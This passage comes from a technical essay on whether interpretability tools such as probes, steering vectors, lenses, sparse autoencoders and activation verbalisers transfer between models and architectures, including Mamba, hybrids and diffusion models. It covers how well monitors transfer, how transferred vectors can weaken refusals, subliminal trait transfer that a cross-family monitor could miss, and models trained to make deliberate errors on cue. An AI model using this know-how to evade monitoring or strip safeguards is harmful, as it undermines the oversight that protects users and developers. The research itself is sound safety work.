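Both procedures give the right answer the highest score, but only the Pizza's score also depends on how far apart a and b are. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the procedures apart. They found that small changes to a network's width or attention could switch it from one procedure to the other, and that some networks ran both at once. A modest change in architecture therefore seemed to lead to a different algorithm, even with the same data.

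Two papers from 2025 dispute this. Gavin McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks all implement a single, more abstract algorithm related to the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from several partial clues. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each circle gives an approximate clue about the answer, and together the clues leave only one candidate. McCracken and colleagues found this in both transformers and multi-layer perceptrons.

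Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and others then made the stronger claim that the Clock and the Pizza are not separate algorithms in the networks that training produces. They grouped all the neurons that used the same circle, rather than studying neurons one at a time, and examined the shape of the representation that each group formed. Across hundreds of circuits, they found equivalent shapes in networks with fixed attention and networks with learned attention.

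The first claim is compatible with Zhong's result, because two networks can combine clues in the same way while obtaining each clue differently, just as the octopus and the fly share a circuit plan but not its cellular details. The second claim conflicts with the result because it concerns the representations themselves. If the second claim is right, Zhong and colleagues mistook variation between individual neurons for a difference between algorithms. Whether or not it is right, a method that examines whole groups of neurons should carry over between these networks more easily than one that relies on the behaviour of single neurons. The networks are also much more alike than Mamba and Pythia are. They differ mainly in whether and how they use attention, and none has a recurrent state.

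## Moving probes and steering vectors from one model to another

If two models have similar features, a probe or steering vector built on one might work on the other. The direct test is to try it. A transferred probe has to classify the second model's activations correctly without having been trained on them, and a transferred steering vector has to change what the second model writes. Both tests are stricter than a similarity score. Steering is the strictest, because a probe can succeed by detecting information that the model never uses.

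### Translating between two sets of coordinates

Because two models use different coordinates, researchers start by learning a translation. They run the same harmless texts through models A and B, record the activations h_A and h_B at one layer of each, and use regression to fit a linear map:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b,

where M is a matrix and b is a constant shift. The theorem about identical outputs guarantees such a map only for final vectors, so experiments have to show how well one works between the middle layers of real models. Because the texts carry no labels for truthfulness, for example, fitting the map can't teach it which direction stands for truth. If a truthfulness vector still works after translation, the two models probably encode truthfulness in corresponding directions.

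A steering vector v is a displacement. If A's state moves from h_A to h_A + v, the translated state moves by

M(h_A + v) + b − (M h_A + b) = Mv,

so B's version of the vector is Mv. A probe is different because it scores a state, by multiplying the activations by a set of weights w and adding up the results. To use it on B, we need to express B's activations in A's coordinates, which takes a map in the reverse direction, h_A ≈ N h_B + c. Then

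w·h_A ≈ w·(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + constant,

so B's version of the probe is Nᵀw. The two rules agree if the map is a pure rotation, but usually they give different vectors.

Suppose model A has two coordinates, t for how true a statement is and s for how formal it is. Model B stores t + s and s instead. M then has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and N has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). In A, the vector (1, 0) is both the steering vector and the probe for truth. The steering vector becomes M(1, 0) = (1, 0), which raises B's t + s by 1 and leaves s unchanged, so only truth changes. The probe becomes Nᵀ(1, 0) = (1, −1), which computes (t + s) − s = t.

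Using the steering-vector rule to move a probe, or the probe rule to move a steering vector, causes errors. A true but very informal statement, with t = 1 and s = −3, gives B the activations (−2, −3). The correct probe, (1, −1), scores it −2 + 3 = 1, while using (1, 0) as the probe scores it −2 and marks it as false. Steering with (1, −1) would raise truth by 2 and also lower formality by 1.

A sparse autoencoder needs both rules because its encoder detects features, as a probe does, while its decoder adds feature directions together. The encoder therefore has to go back through N, and the decoder goes forward through M.

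### Between sizes of the same model

Models of different sizes from one family usually share a tokenizer and much of their training data, so they should be the easiest to translate between. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted linear maps between the activations of models within the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. To test a map, they ran text through the early layers of one model, translated the activations, and ran the remaining layers of the other model on the result. Going from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium gave a loss of 3.08, about the same as the small model alone (3.07) and worse than the medium one (2.77). Going from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to the 9-billion one gave 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36), so even within a family, translating with a linear map can make predictions much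 worse.

Probes still worked well despite the loss. Averaged over eight classification datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70M classified Pythia-160M's activations about as accurately as a probe trained on Pythia-160M itself. Sparse autoencoders did much worse, and in the Gemma pair the transferred autoencoder left up to 42% of the variation in the activations unexplained. One reason is that a transferred autoencoder can detect features in only as many dimensions as the smaller model has. It was still useful as a starting point for training. When Chen and colleagues trained an autoencoder for Pythia-160M from the transferred one, it explained about 90% of the variation after 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch.

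Their steering vectors made Gemma answer in another European language without being asked. The transferred vectors worked almost as well as the target model's own for some languages and hardly at all for others, with few results in between. In GPT-2, features for meanings, such as food, also tended to transfer either very well or badly, while structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. As in the comparison of Mamba with Pythia, a good average is therefore little evidence of how well a concept such as deception will transfer.

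Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a map from one model to another without running any text through them. They fitted it to the vectors each model uses to score possible next tokens, using 100,000 tokens matched between the two models. Mapped steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters usually changed the 8-billion-parameter model's answers much as its own vectors did, on traits such as sycophancy and short-sightedness. Lee and colleagues suggest this works because the residual stream is a running sum, so a vector added in an early layer still affects the token scores at the end. That explanation may not hold as well for models with a modified residual stream, such as DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3.

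Some vectors also carry over to much larger models. *VERS* (2026) describes a direction that makes Qwen3-1.7B reason more briefly and express less doubt. Translated versions had the same effect in every larger Qwen3 model tested, up to one with 235 billion parameters, although each model needed its own steering strength. A more elaborate tool, which describes an activation in words and then rebuilds it from the description, carried over only partly. The rebuilt activations captured 63% of the variation in the original model but only 33% to 39% in two larger ones, and the descriptions contained little that was specific to the larger models. A tool transferred from a small model may therefore miss things that only the larger model has learned.

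In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) studied directions linked to unsafe tool calls, in which a model proposes a harmful action through software even if its written answer is a refusal. They transferred these directions to larger models of the same families, with up to 70 billion parameters, using maps fitted only on harmless tool use. They still used labelled examples from each larger model to choose the layer, and they tuned the strength separately. The relative depth of the best layer also changed, from layer 21 of 34 in the smaller Ministral model to layer 20 of 40 in the larger one.

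### Between families

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) gives the clearest comparison across developers. Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on 12,800 neutral texts, then transferred probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and for positive sentiment between every pair of models, both ways.

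They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 50% for guessing. For probes, the table shows how far the carried probe scored above 50%, as a share of how far the receiving model's own probe did. For steering, it shows the carried vector's effect as a share of the native vector's, with both vectors at strengths that disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

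| From → to | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Probes kept more of their performance than steering vectors in 11 of the 12 cases, but this measure overstates how well the probes transferred. The native probes score 96% to 98%, so a noticeably weaker probe loses only a few points. On a scale without that ceiling, the transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of their performance and did better than steering vectors in nine cases. The map may also account for some of the loss in steering, since it predicted 48% to 70% of the variation in the receiving model's activations on neutral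 text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

The choice of rule mattered as much as in the two-dimensional example. Probes moved into Gemma with the steering rule kept at most 17% of their margin, and one did worse than guessing. Steering vectors moved out of Gemma with the probe rule had between −13% and 7% of the native effect. A team that used the wrong rule could easily conclude that two models don't share a concept when they do.

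Sadeghi and Becker tested two transformers and one hybrid, Qwen3.5-9B, which uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers, though they didn't set out to compare architectures. On average, probes kept 88% of their margin in pairs that include Qwen and 89% in pairs that don't. Steering vectors kept 69% in pairs with Qwen and 62% in pairs without. Transfer between a transformer and a hybrid therefore lost about as much as transfer between two transformers from different developers. This is encouraging for line 3 of the opening argument, but it rests on three models and two concepts. A hybrid also still has MLPs, a residual stream and some ordinary attention, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a purely recurrent model.

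A carried vector can also work without resembling the target model's own vector. When Sadeghi and Becker carried sentiment vectors into Gemma, the carried vectors were almost perpendicular to Gemma's own, or pointed slightly away from it, but had 70% and 72% of its effect. Most of the length of Gemma's own vector seems to lie in directions unrelated to sentiment. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar result for models that handle both images and text. It used maps fitted on 3,000 ordinary photographs to carry text-derived emotion vectors between several pairs of models. The carried vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.18 to 0.29 with the target models' own vectors (1 means the same direction), but they steered the models towards the intended emotions. The maps didn't improve steering for every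 pair.

The largest comparison, *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026), covers 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It trains a more flexible map that can combine several layers of one model to predict a layer of the other. Restricting the map to a single source layer made it much less accurate, so information in one layer of a model may be spread over several layers of another. For a given prompt, the real activations nearest to the translated ones were the correct match 81% to 85% of the time.

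Good matching between models didn't guarantee a good probe. Sudakov and colleagues moved probes that detect when a model is about to give a false answer to a trivia question. The moved probes scored 0.66 to 0.69 on the ranking measure that Sadeghi and Becker used, where guessing scores 0.5. This beat every other mapping method Sudakov and colleagues tried, but a monitor that ranks a third of pairs wrongly would miss many errors or raise many false alarms. Moved vectors can also weaken a model's refusals or make its actions less safe, as both Sudakov and colleagues and Bonás and colleagues found.

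### From language models to image and video generators

In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) transferred a safety direction from language models to image and video generators. They computed the direction as the average difference in activations between harmless and unsafe prompts, using 1,000 pairs. The prompts in each pair describe nearly the same scene, but one is violent, sexual or otherwise unsafe. They fitted the map from the language model's activations to the generator's on 27,000 harmless texts, so they needed no unsafe data from the generator. A map fitted this way can change a vector's length arbitrarily, so they rescaled the transferred direction to suit the size of the generator's activations. Steering was weaker and less reliable without this rescaling.

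They then gave four image generators 4,703 prompts that tend to produce unsafe pictures, and counted a picture as unsafe if either of two automatic detectors flagged it. With directions from Llama-3.1-8B and a map fitted by regression, the share of unsafe pictures was:

| Image generator | No steering | Generator's own vector | Carried vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7% | 8.5% | 11.0% | 28.1% |
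| Flux1-Dev | 28.6% | 9.6% | 12.4% | 29.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4% | 16.3% | 17.1% | 22.2% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4% | 9.1% | 10.5% | 17.1% |

The transferred vectors worked nearly as well as the generators' own. Vectors from Qwen3.5-9B, the hybrid, also reduced the share to between 10% and 16%. But in Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, a random vector produced more than two-thirds of the reduction, apparently by disrupting the pictures in general, since they also matched their prompts less well. The two Flux models provide better evidence because the random vector had almost no effect on them.

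Poppi and colleagues also tried a map restricted to rotation, which usually led to fewer unsafe pictures. In Z-Image-Turbo, only 0.2% were unsafe, but a standard measure of how far pictures depart from real ones rose from 31.7 to 73.5, so some of that apparent safety came from spoiling the pictures. Larger source models didn't help much either. Directions from the bigger Llama and Mistral models preserved the pictures better but removed less unsafe content.

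Poppi and colleagues added the vector to each image generator's text encoder, a language model that turns the prompt into activations. They did not add a transferred vector directly to the part that produces the picture by removing noise. They used the same approach with a video generator, where steering also reduced unsafe output. Their results show transfer between language models of different kinds, but leave open whether a vector could be moved into a diffusion model's own layers.

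### A good match that rarely changed the output

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, tried to transfer a model's whole activation vector for a question, which is harder than moving one direction. A small neural network, instead of a linear map, translated the vector, which was then put into another model while that model was writing. The models were Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, which are transformers that read from left to right, and FLAN-T5-base, which has an encoder that reads the whole text at once.

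In the first test, the translated vector for each of 20 questions counted as a match if it was closer to the receiving model's own vector for that question than to its vectors for the other 19. Nine or ten of the 20 matched in each of the three pairs of left-to-right models, compared with one expected by chance. Only one matched from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, so Cárdenas Piepereit didn't test that pair any further.

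For the second test, the receiving model saw only the word "Answer:" as its prompt, with the translated vector inserted at a middle layer. The text it wrote then had to be closer to the original question than to the other 19. Ten questions, each tried three times, gave 30 trials per pair:

| From → to | Correct vector inserted | Wrong question's vector inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → Phi-3 | 23.3% | 0% |
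| Qwen2 → Mistral | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 → Mistral | 0% | 3.3% |

Only the first pair showed an effect, in seven of 30 trials. The corrected p-value of 0.047 is barely below the usual threshold, and it is probably too low because the test treats three attempts at the same question as independent. Even the successful outputs were only loosely related to the original question. For example, after receiving the vector for a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle, Phi-3 wrote about how many legs animals have.

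Mistral had matched as well as Phi-3 in the first test, so a good match between activations didn't predict an effect on the output. The reason is unclear. Cárdenas Piepereit inserted the vector at only one layer and used compressed versions of Phi-3 and Mistral. Replacing a whole activation vector also requires the whole translation to be accurate, whereas steering requires only one direction to be translated accurately and leaves the rest of the activation in place.

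The failure with FLAN-T5 probably doesn't rule out transfer to encoders. Poppi and colleagues successfully transferred safety directions to the encoder used by the Flux generators, which is a much larger model from the same T5 family. Architecture could still make transfer harder, but the two studies also differ in model size, training texts and the kind of object they transferred.

### What passes only between relatives

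In all these cases, researchers carry a direction between models that may have trained separately. Alex Cloud and colleagues, who reported subliminal learning in 2025, found that it generally works only if the teacher and student models start from the same weights, or nearly the same ones. In one experiment, a teacher model is instructed to be obsessed with cats and then continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student model trained on those numbers sometimes develops a preference for cats too.

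A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and acquiring the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On any input x, the teacher's outputs then change by about J(x)d, where the matrix J(x) describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes a small training step to copy the teacher's output, its weights move by a multiple of J(x)ᵀJ(x)d. The part of this movement that lies along d is proportional to

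d·J(x)ᵀJ(x)d = |J(x)d|²,

which can't be negative. So whatever the input is about, copying the teacher moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them. A student that started from other weights has a different J, so the same numbers could push it in any direction.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) lists cases of subliminal learning in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, but attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of training that adjusts only a small set of added weights. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that the signal partly overlaps between related traits, so students can pick up related traits as well as the teacher's own.

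Two separately trained models may well both have a direction for cats, and a linear map might carry it from one to the other. But they don't share the accidental connection, within one set of weights, between a preference for cats and continuing a list of numbers in a certain way. Models can therefore represent a concept similarly and still differ in how it affects unrelated behaviour. Subliminal learning depends on shared descent, which biologists call homology, so it can pass more plausibly between K3 and a descendant such as K3.1 Pro than between either of them and a model built from scratch. This dependence also limits how well one model can monitor another, because a monitor from a different family could find nothing in the numbers that suggests cats.

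## Interpretability tools applied to new architectures

Rerunning a tool's procedure on a new model requires less similarity between the old and new models than moving a finished probe or steering vector, because the new model only needs the parts the procedure works on. Nearly every neural network has activations to probe, but a purely recurrent model has no attention weights to inspect. Barez and colleagues still list transfer to architectures other than transformers among the field's open problems.

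| Tool | What it needs | Change for a recurrent model | Change for a diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | None | Choose which pass to read |
| Steering vector | Activations to add a vector to | None, but the state is a second target | Choose the passes and positions |
| Tuned lens | A residual stream that leads to token scores | Retrain | Retrain, perhaps for each stage of refinement |
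| Sparse autoencoder | Many activations | Retrain | Retrain for blank and filled positions |
| Attention analysis | Attention weights | Calculate equivalent weights | Account for attention in both directions |
| Attribution | A rule for each kind of component | Add rules for gates and state updates | Handle the word choices between passes |
| Circuit tracing | Separable components and an output to measure | Study layers and states instead of heads | Trace across many passes |

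### Steering vectors, lenses and probes on recurrent models

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, reran three transformer methods on Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent architectures.

For steering, the researchers used multiple-choice questions to compute a vector for each of seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and willingness to accept correction. They could apply the method to recurrent models without changes because these models, like transformers, have a residual stream.

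The fairest comparison is between Mamba and BTLM, a transformer of similar size with the same training text and chat training. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points in Mamba and 20 in BTLM, and barely affected sycophancy or refusal in either. RWKV responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours but more consistently. All these figures come from the layer that worked best at each steering strength, so they show the largest effects found in both architectures.

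Recurrent models can also be steered through their state. Paulo and colleagues subtracted one average state from another to get a steering vector and, in one demonstration, added it only once, just before the model's answer. A vector for French minus English made RWKV respond in French to an English request for a dog story. Steering the state and the residual stream together usually worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. Paulo and colleagues suggest the effects don't fully add up because the residual stream feeds into the state, so steering the stream already changes the state.

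The tuned lens estimates which token a model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. The final token scores are

scores = Norm(h + updates from later layers) · W,

where h is the activation at the chosen layer, Norm rescales the vector and W converts it into one score per token. Leaving out the later updates gives a rough reading known as the logit lens. The tuned lens improves on it by first applying a learned linear map to h, trained to bring the reading close to the model's final prediction. In both Mamba and RWKV, the tuned lens beat the logit lens at every layer and its predictions improved steadily with depth, as in transformers.

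In Mamba's early layers, though, the lens mostly returned the current token instead of the next one, which might mislead a researcher into thinking the model starts by predicting that each token will repeat. These Mamba models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores, so an activation that has changed little since the input still decodes to the input token.

In the test most relevant to safety, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice, then tested whether the probes could pick out the correct answers on hard questions with Bob. Six kinds of probe averaged 0.71 to 0.78 on Mamba and 0.66 to 0.75 on BTLM, where 0.5 is chance. The paper's summary gives one BTLM average as 0.52, but the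 task-by-task scores average 0.71. In both models, most probes were nearly perfect on sentiment and close to chance on modular addition and squaring. Probes like these would make a poor monitor on hard questions, but they did no worse on Mamba, the recurrent model, than on BTLM.

### Hidden attention in Mamba

A transformer's attention weights show how much each earlier token contributes to the current one in a given head. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed how to calculate similar weights for Mamba. A Mamba layer processes many channels in parallel. In each channel, let x_t be the input at token t, h_t the state and y_t the output. Then

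h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t, and y_t = C_t h_t,

where A_t, B_t and C_t depend on the current token. If the state starts empty, substituting each step into the next gives, for the third token,

y₃ = C₃B₃x₃ + C₃A₃B₂x₂ + C₃A₃A₂B₁x₁.

So the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, as in attention. The weight that token i gives to an earlier token j is

α_ij = C_i (A_i ⋯ A_{j+1}) B_j.

Suppose the state is a single number, every B and C is 1, A₂ is 0.9 and A₃ is 0.5. The third output then weights the three tokens by 0.45, 0.5 and 1. If A₃ were 0, this channel's state would lose the first two tokens, and no later token could recover them from it.

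Unlike ordinary attention weights, Mamba's can be negative and needn't sum to one. Vision-Mamba-Tiny, an image model, has 384 channels per layer, each with its own weights, while a comparable transformer has three attention heads. Each channel's weights are also a sum over the entries of its state, so Ali and colleagues estimate that Mamba has about a thousand times as many attention matrices as a transformer. They average over the channels to get a readable map, but averaging could hide channels that behave differently.

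Ali and colleagues tested the maps on image classifiers by erasing pixels, starting with those the map marked as least relevant. If a map is good, accuracy should stay high for as long as possible. With maps from a method adapted from transformers, accuracy averaged 39.6% for Mamba and 48.1% for the transformer. However, Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, and the researchers warn against using such scores to decide which model is easier to explain.

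### Repairing attribution

The hidden weights describe only the state update. A Mamba layer also has a convolution that blends neighbouring tokens, a nonlinear function, and a gate that multiplies the result by a second signal computed from the input. Attribution methods divide a model's output among the parts of its input, so they have to account for all of these operations.

One such method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output score and passes it back through the network. Its central rule is that each layer must pass on exactly as much relevance as it receives. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) found that a basic version of the method breaks this rule in Mamba's nonlinear function, state update and gate.

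The problem is easiest to see in the gate. If the gate multiplies two signals, each proportional to the input x, its output is y = ax · bx = abx². The basic method calculates relevance as the slope times the input, which is 2abx · x = 2y, or twice what the gate received. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues correct this by treating half of the product as a constant. For the state update, they hold A, B and C constant at their values for the given input.

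The test of these results was to remove parts of the input in order of relevance. The score is high if removing the most relevant parts first does much more damage than removing the least relevant parts first. A random ordering scores about zero.

| Method | Film reviews, Mamba-130M | Photographs, Vim-S |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| Hidden attention | 0.66 | 2.43 |
| Hidden attention combined with gradients | 1.19 | 2.68 |
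| MambaLRP without the state-update repair | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| MambaLRP | 1.98 | 4.72 |

The basic method runs on Mamba without errors and produces a heat map for every input, but the maps are almost worthless. The repaired method revealed that a photo classifier was relying on a Chinese watermark. Like Mamba, other new architectures use multiplicative gates, so the method probably needs similar repairs to work on them.

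### A partial circuit in Mamba

Circuit tracing has to change more, because researchers usually describe a transformer's circuits in terms of attention heads. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a task that other researchers had already traced in GPT-2. A prompt introduces Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, then stops just before naming the person Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to, and the model has to continue with "Lucas". Mamba-370m gets about 96% of these prompts right.

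Ensign and Garriga-Alonso looked for the parts responsible by replacing activations with those from a prompt in which one name was different. They found the following:

1. Layers 0 and 39, of 48, matter most. Replacing their inputs changes the answer more than replacing any other layer's.
2. Layer 39 moves information between tokens. When the researchers blocked such movement in every layer and restored it one layer at a time, they always needed layers 15 and 39 to reach about 90% accuracy. They needed layer 0 in only 18% of cases, so it probably works mostly on each token separately.
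3. The convolution in layer 39 shifts each name one position forward before it enters the state. The same "off-by-one" pattern appeared in the earlier comparison of Mamba-130M with Pythia.
4. The names are stored in a simple additive form. Subtracting one name's average activation and adding another's changed the answer as intended more than 95% of the time.
5. Layer 39 writes the relevant information at the last position, where the model gives its answer.

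A name's first mention and its repetition play different roles in the fourth step. Layer 39's convolution reaches back only two tokens, which is too few to distinguish them, so an earlier layer must mark which names are repeated. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso don't know how that layer does this, how the later layers turn layer 39's output into an answer, or why the names move forward by one position.

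They also adapted an automatic method that estimates the importance of every connection between layers. A network pruned to only the important connections got 88% of new prompts right. This shows that automatic circuit discovery can run on Mamba, but it doesn't explain what each connection does. The evidence comes from one small model and four sentence templates.

The researchers could not have known from the GPT-2 circuit to look in layer 39. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) distinguishes five ways in which components of two models can correspond: function, position, when they develop in training, how they relate to other components, and location in weight space. Trott tested position and developmental timing on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia. The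 heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps in all four sizes, but their positions varied more. So even between transformers, a claim about what a component does is more likely to carry over than a claim about where it is.

### Mixture-of-experts models and neurons

Many of the largest models, including DeepSeek-V4, have a **mixture-of-experts** design. A layer has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one. A router scores the experts for each token and runs only those with the highest scores.

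Mixture-of-experts models have a residual stream, so probes and steering vectors need no redesign. But routing can make the effects of steering less predictable. Suppose the last place will go to one of two experts, with scores of 0.51 and 0.49. A steering vector that lowers the first score by 0.03 causes the other expert to run instead, while a slightly weaker vector does not change which one runs. Replacing activations to trace a circuit can cause the same kind of switch, so researchers should compare which experts run with and without the intervention.

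*RouterInterp* (2026) introduces a method for interpreting the router's choices, to complement existing tools for attention, MLPs and activations. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) instead uses individual experts as the unit of analysis.

Researchers may also be able to study single neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that the company Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. If so, the model's output on any given token depends mostly on a small share of its neurons.

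Researchers would have less need for sparse autoencoders if single neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that neurons seemed to mix unrelated properties mostly because of fixable problems in early models. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in InceptionV1, an older vision network, were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were when the network had newer architectural features and the same size and training data. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, but it suggests that architectural changes can make interpretability easier as well as harder.

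Using a model's neurons also requires no extra training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) treats each MLP neuron in a language model as a built-in steering vector, because it always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. In open-weight models, selected neurons steered behaviour about as well as methods that require training. They detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This approach could help researchers start studying a new mixture-of-experts or hybrid model quickly. It would need adapting for the original Mamba, which has no separate MLPs.

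### Hybrid models

Probes already work on at least one hybrid model, Qwen3.5-9B. Sadeghi and Becker found that probes trained directly on it performed about as well as probes trained on two transformers.

Attention analysis is harder because only some of a hybrid's layers have ordinary attention weights. The recurrent layers can be unrolled as in Mamba. Gated DeltaNet, for example, updates a matrix S at each token:

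S_t = S_{t−1}M_t + β_t v_t k_tᵀ, with M_t = a_t(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ).

Here k_t and v_t are the token's key and value, β_t sets how strongly the layer writes, and a_t sets how much of the old state it keeps. When token i looks up its query q_i, the value of an earlier token j gets the weight

β_j k_jᵀ M_{j+1} ⋯ M_i q_i.

This gives one weight per head for each pair of tokens, which is simpler than in Mamba. But if a later token has the same key as j and β is 1, M removes everything stored under that key, so j's weight falls to zero. A map of these weights therefore shows which earlier tokens still contribute, but not whether a token mattered before it was overwritten. A circuit in a hybrid may also pass through both kinds of layer, so tracing it can require both transformer and recurrent methods.

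### Models that don't make a single left-to-right pass

In a left-to-right transformer, information flows from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. Once the model has processed a token, that token's activations don't change. Researchers can therefore look for causes in a fixed order.

A diffusion model recomputes its activations at every pass, and each position can usually draw on text to its left and right. With 100 tokens and 32 layers, a left-to-right model produces 3,200 residual-stream vectors, one for each token after each layer. A diffusion model that makes 20 passes produces 64,000. A word may depend on another word further to the right that the model filled in two passes earlier.

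Researchers must therefore decide what to explain, such as the finished text or the probability of one word at a given pass. Tracing the finished text back to the start is difficult because the model chooses words between passes, and these all-or-nothing choices have no usable gradient for gradient-based attribution. Researchers can still explain each pass separately, but that leaves out how the passes affect one another.

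*DLM-Scope* (2026) adapts sparse autoencoders to diffusion models. A blank position in these models has no word, so any specific information in its activations must come from the surrounding text. *DLM-Scope* therefore trains one autoencoder only on blank positions and another only on filled ones. The training method is the same as for transformers, but features found at one kind of position may not describe activations at the other.

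Some models reason in hidden states, without writing the steps down. Some of these run the same block of layers several times before each token. Others feed the final activation vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues trained a model of the second kind and found that a single vector could represent several possible next steps at once. A tool that decodes such a vector into only its most likely word would miss the alternatives.

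When a model repeats its layers, each layer has the same weights on every loop but may do different work, so a probe trained on one loop could fail on another. testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether current techniques work on the labs' unpublished architectures, but expects at least some to carry over, perhaps until fully recurrent models become the norm.

### Translating activations into text

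Most of these tools are limited to what a researcher has specified in advance or to a fixed list of features or tokens. Newer ones describe activations in ordinary language. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. This requires examples that pair activations with questions and known answers.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. Their tool has two parts: a verbaliser that describes an activation vector in words, and a reconstructor that turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the original. The share of variation it recovers is

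1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation),

and it reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the autoencoders they evaluated.

These autoencoders need retraining for each model. Both parts start as copies of the model under study, and they learn to describe the activations of one of its layers. Plain copies produce nonsense because the verbaliser has never received an activation vector in place of a word. The team therefore trains both parts on text summaries first and then uses reinforcement learning. *VERS* moved an autoencoder of this kind to larger models instead of training new ones, and it recovered much less of the variation.

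The same method should work on most left-to-right models, including recurrent ones, because it needs only a place to insert a vector and a way to generate text. For a diffusion model, researchers would also have to decide which denoising passes to describe.

The descriptions have already helped to find a problem in training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and descriptions of its activations suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to training data in which someone had translated the prompts, but not the answers, into English. However, the descriptions can contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, the verbaliser might name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more reliable.

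The Jacobian lens is an alternative that takes less compute. It finds the concepts represented at a layer by estimating how small changes in the layer's activations would affect the output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which is still a single linear map per layer. Its public demonstration uses Qwen3.6-27B, from the same series as the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B. However, fitting the J++ lens involves layer-wise relevance propagation, which had to be modified to work properly on Mamba. With a new kind of layer, the lens could therefore still run but be less accurate.

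In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic now relies more on tools that translate activations into text. It uses them as the basis for monitors in production, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

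### Checking that a reading is faithful

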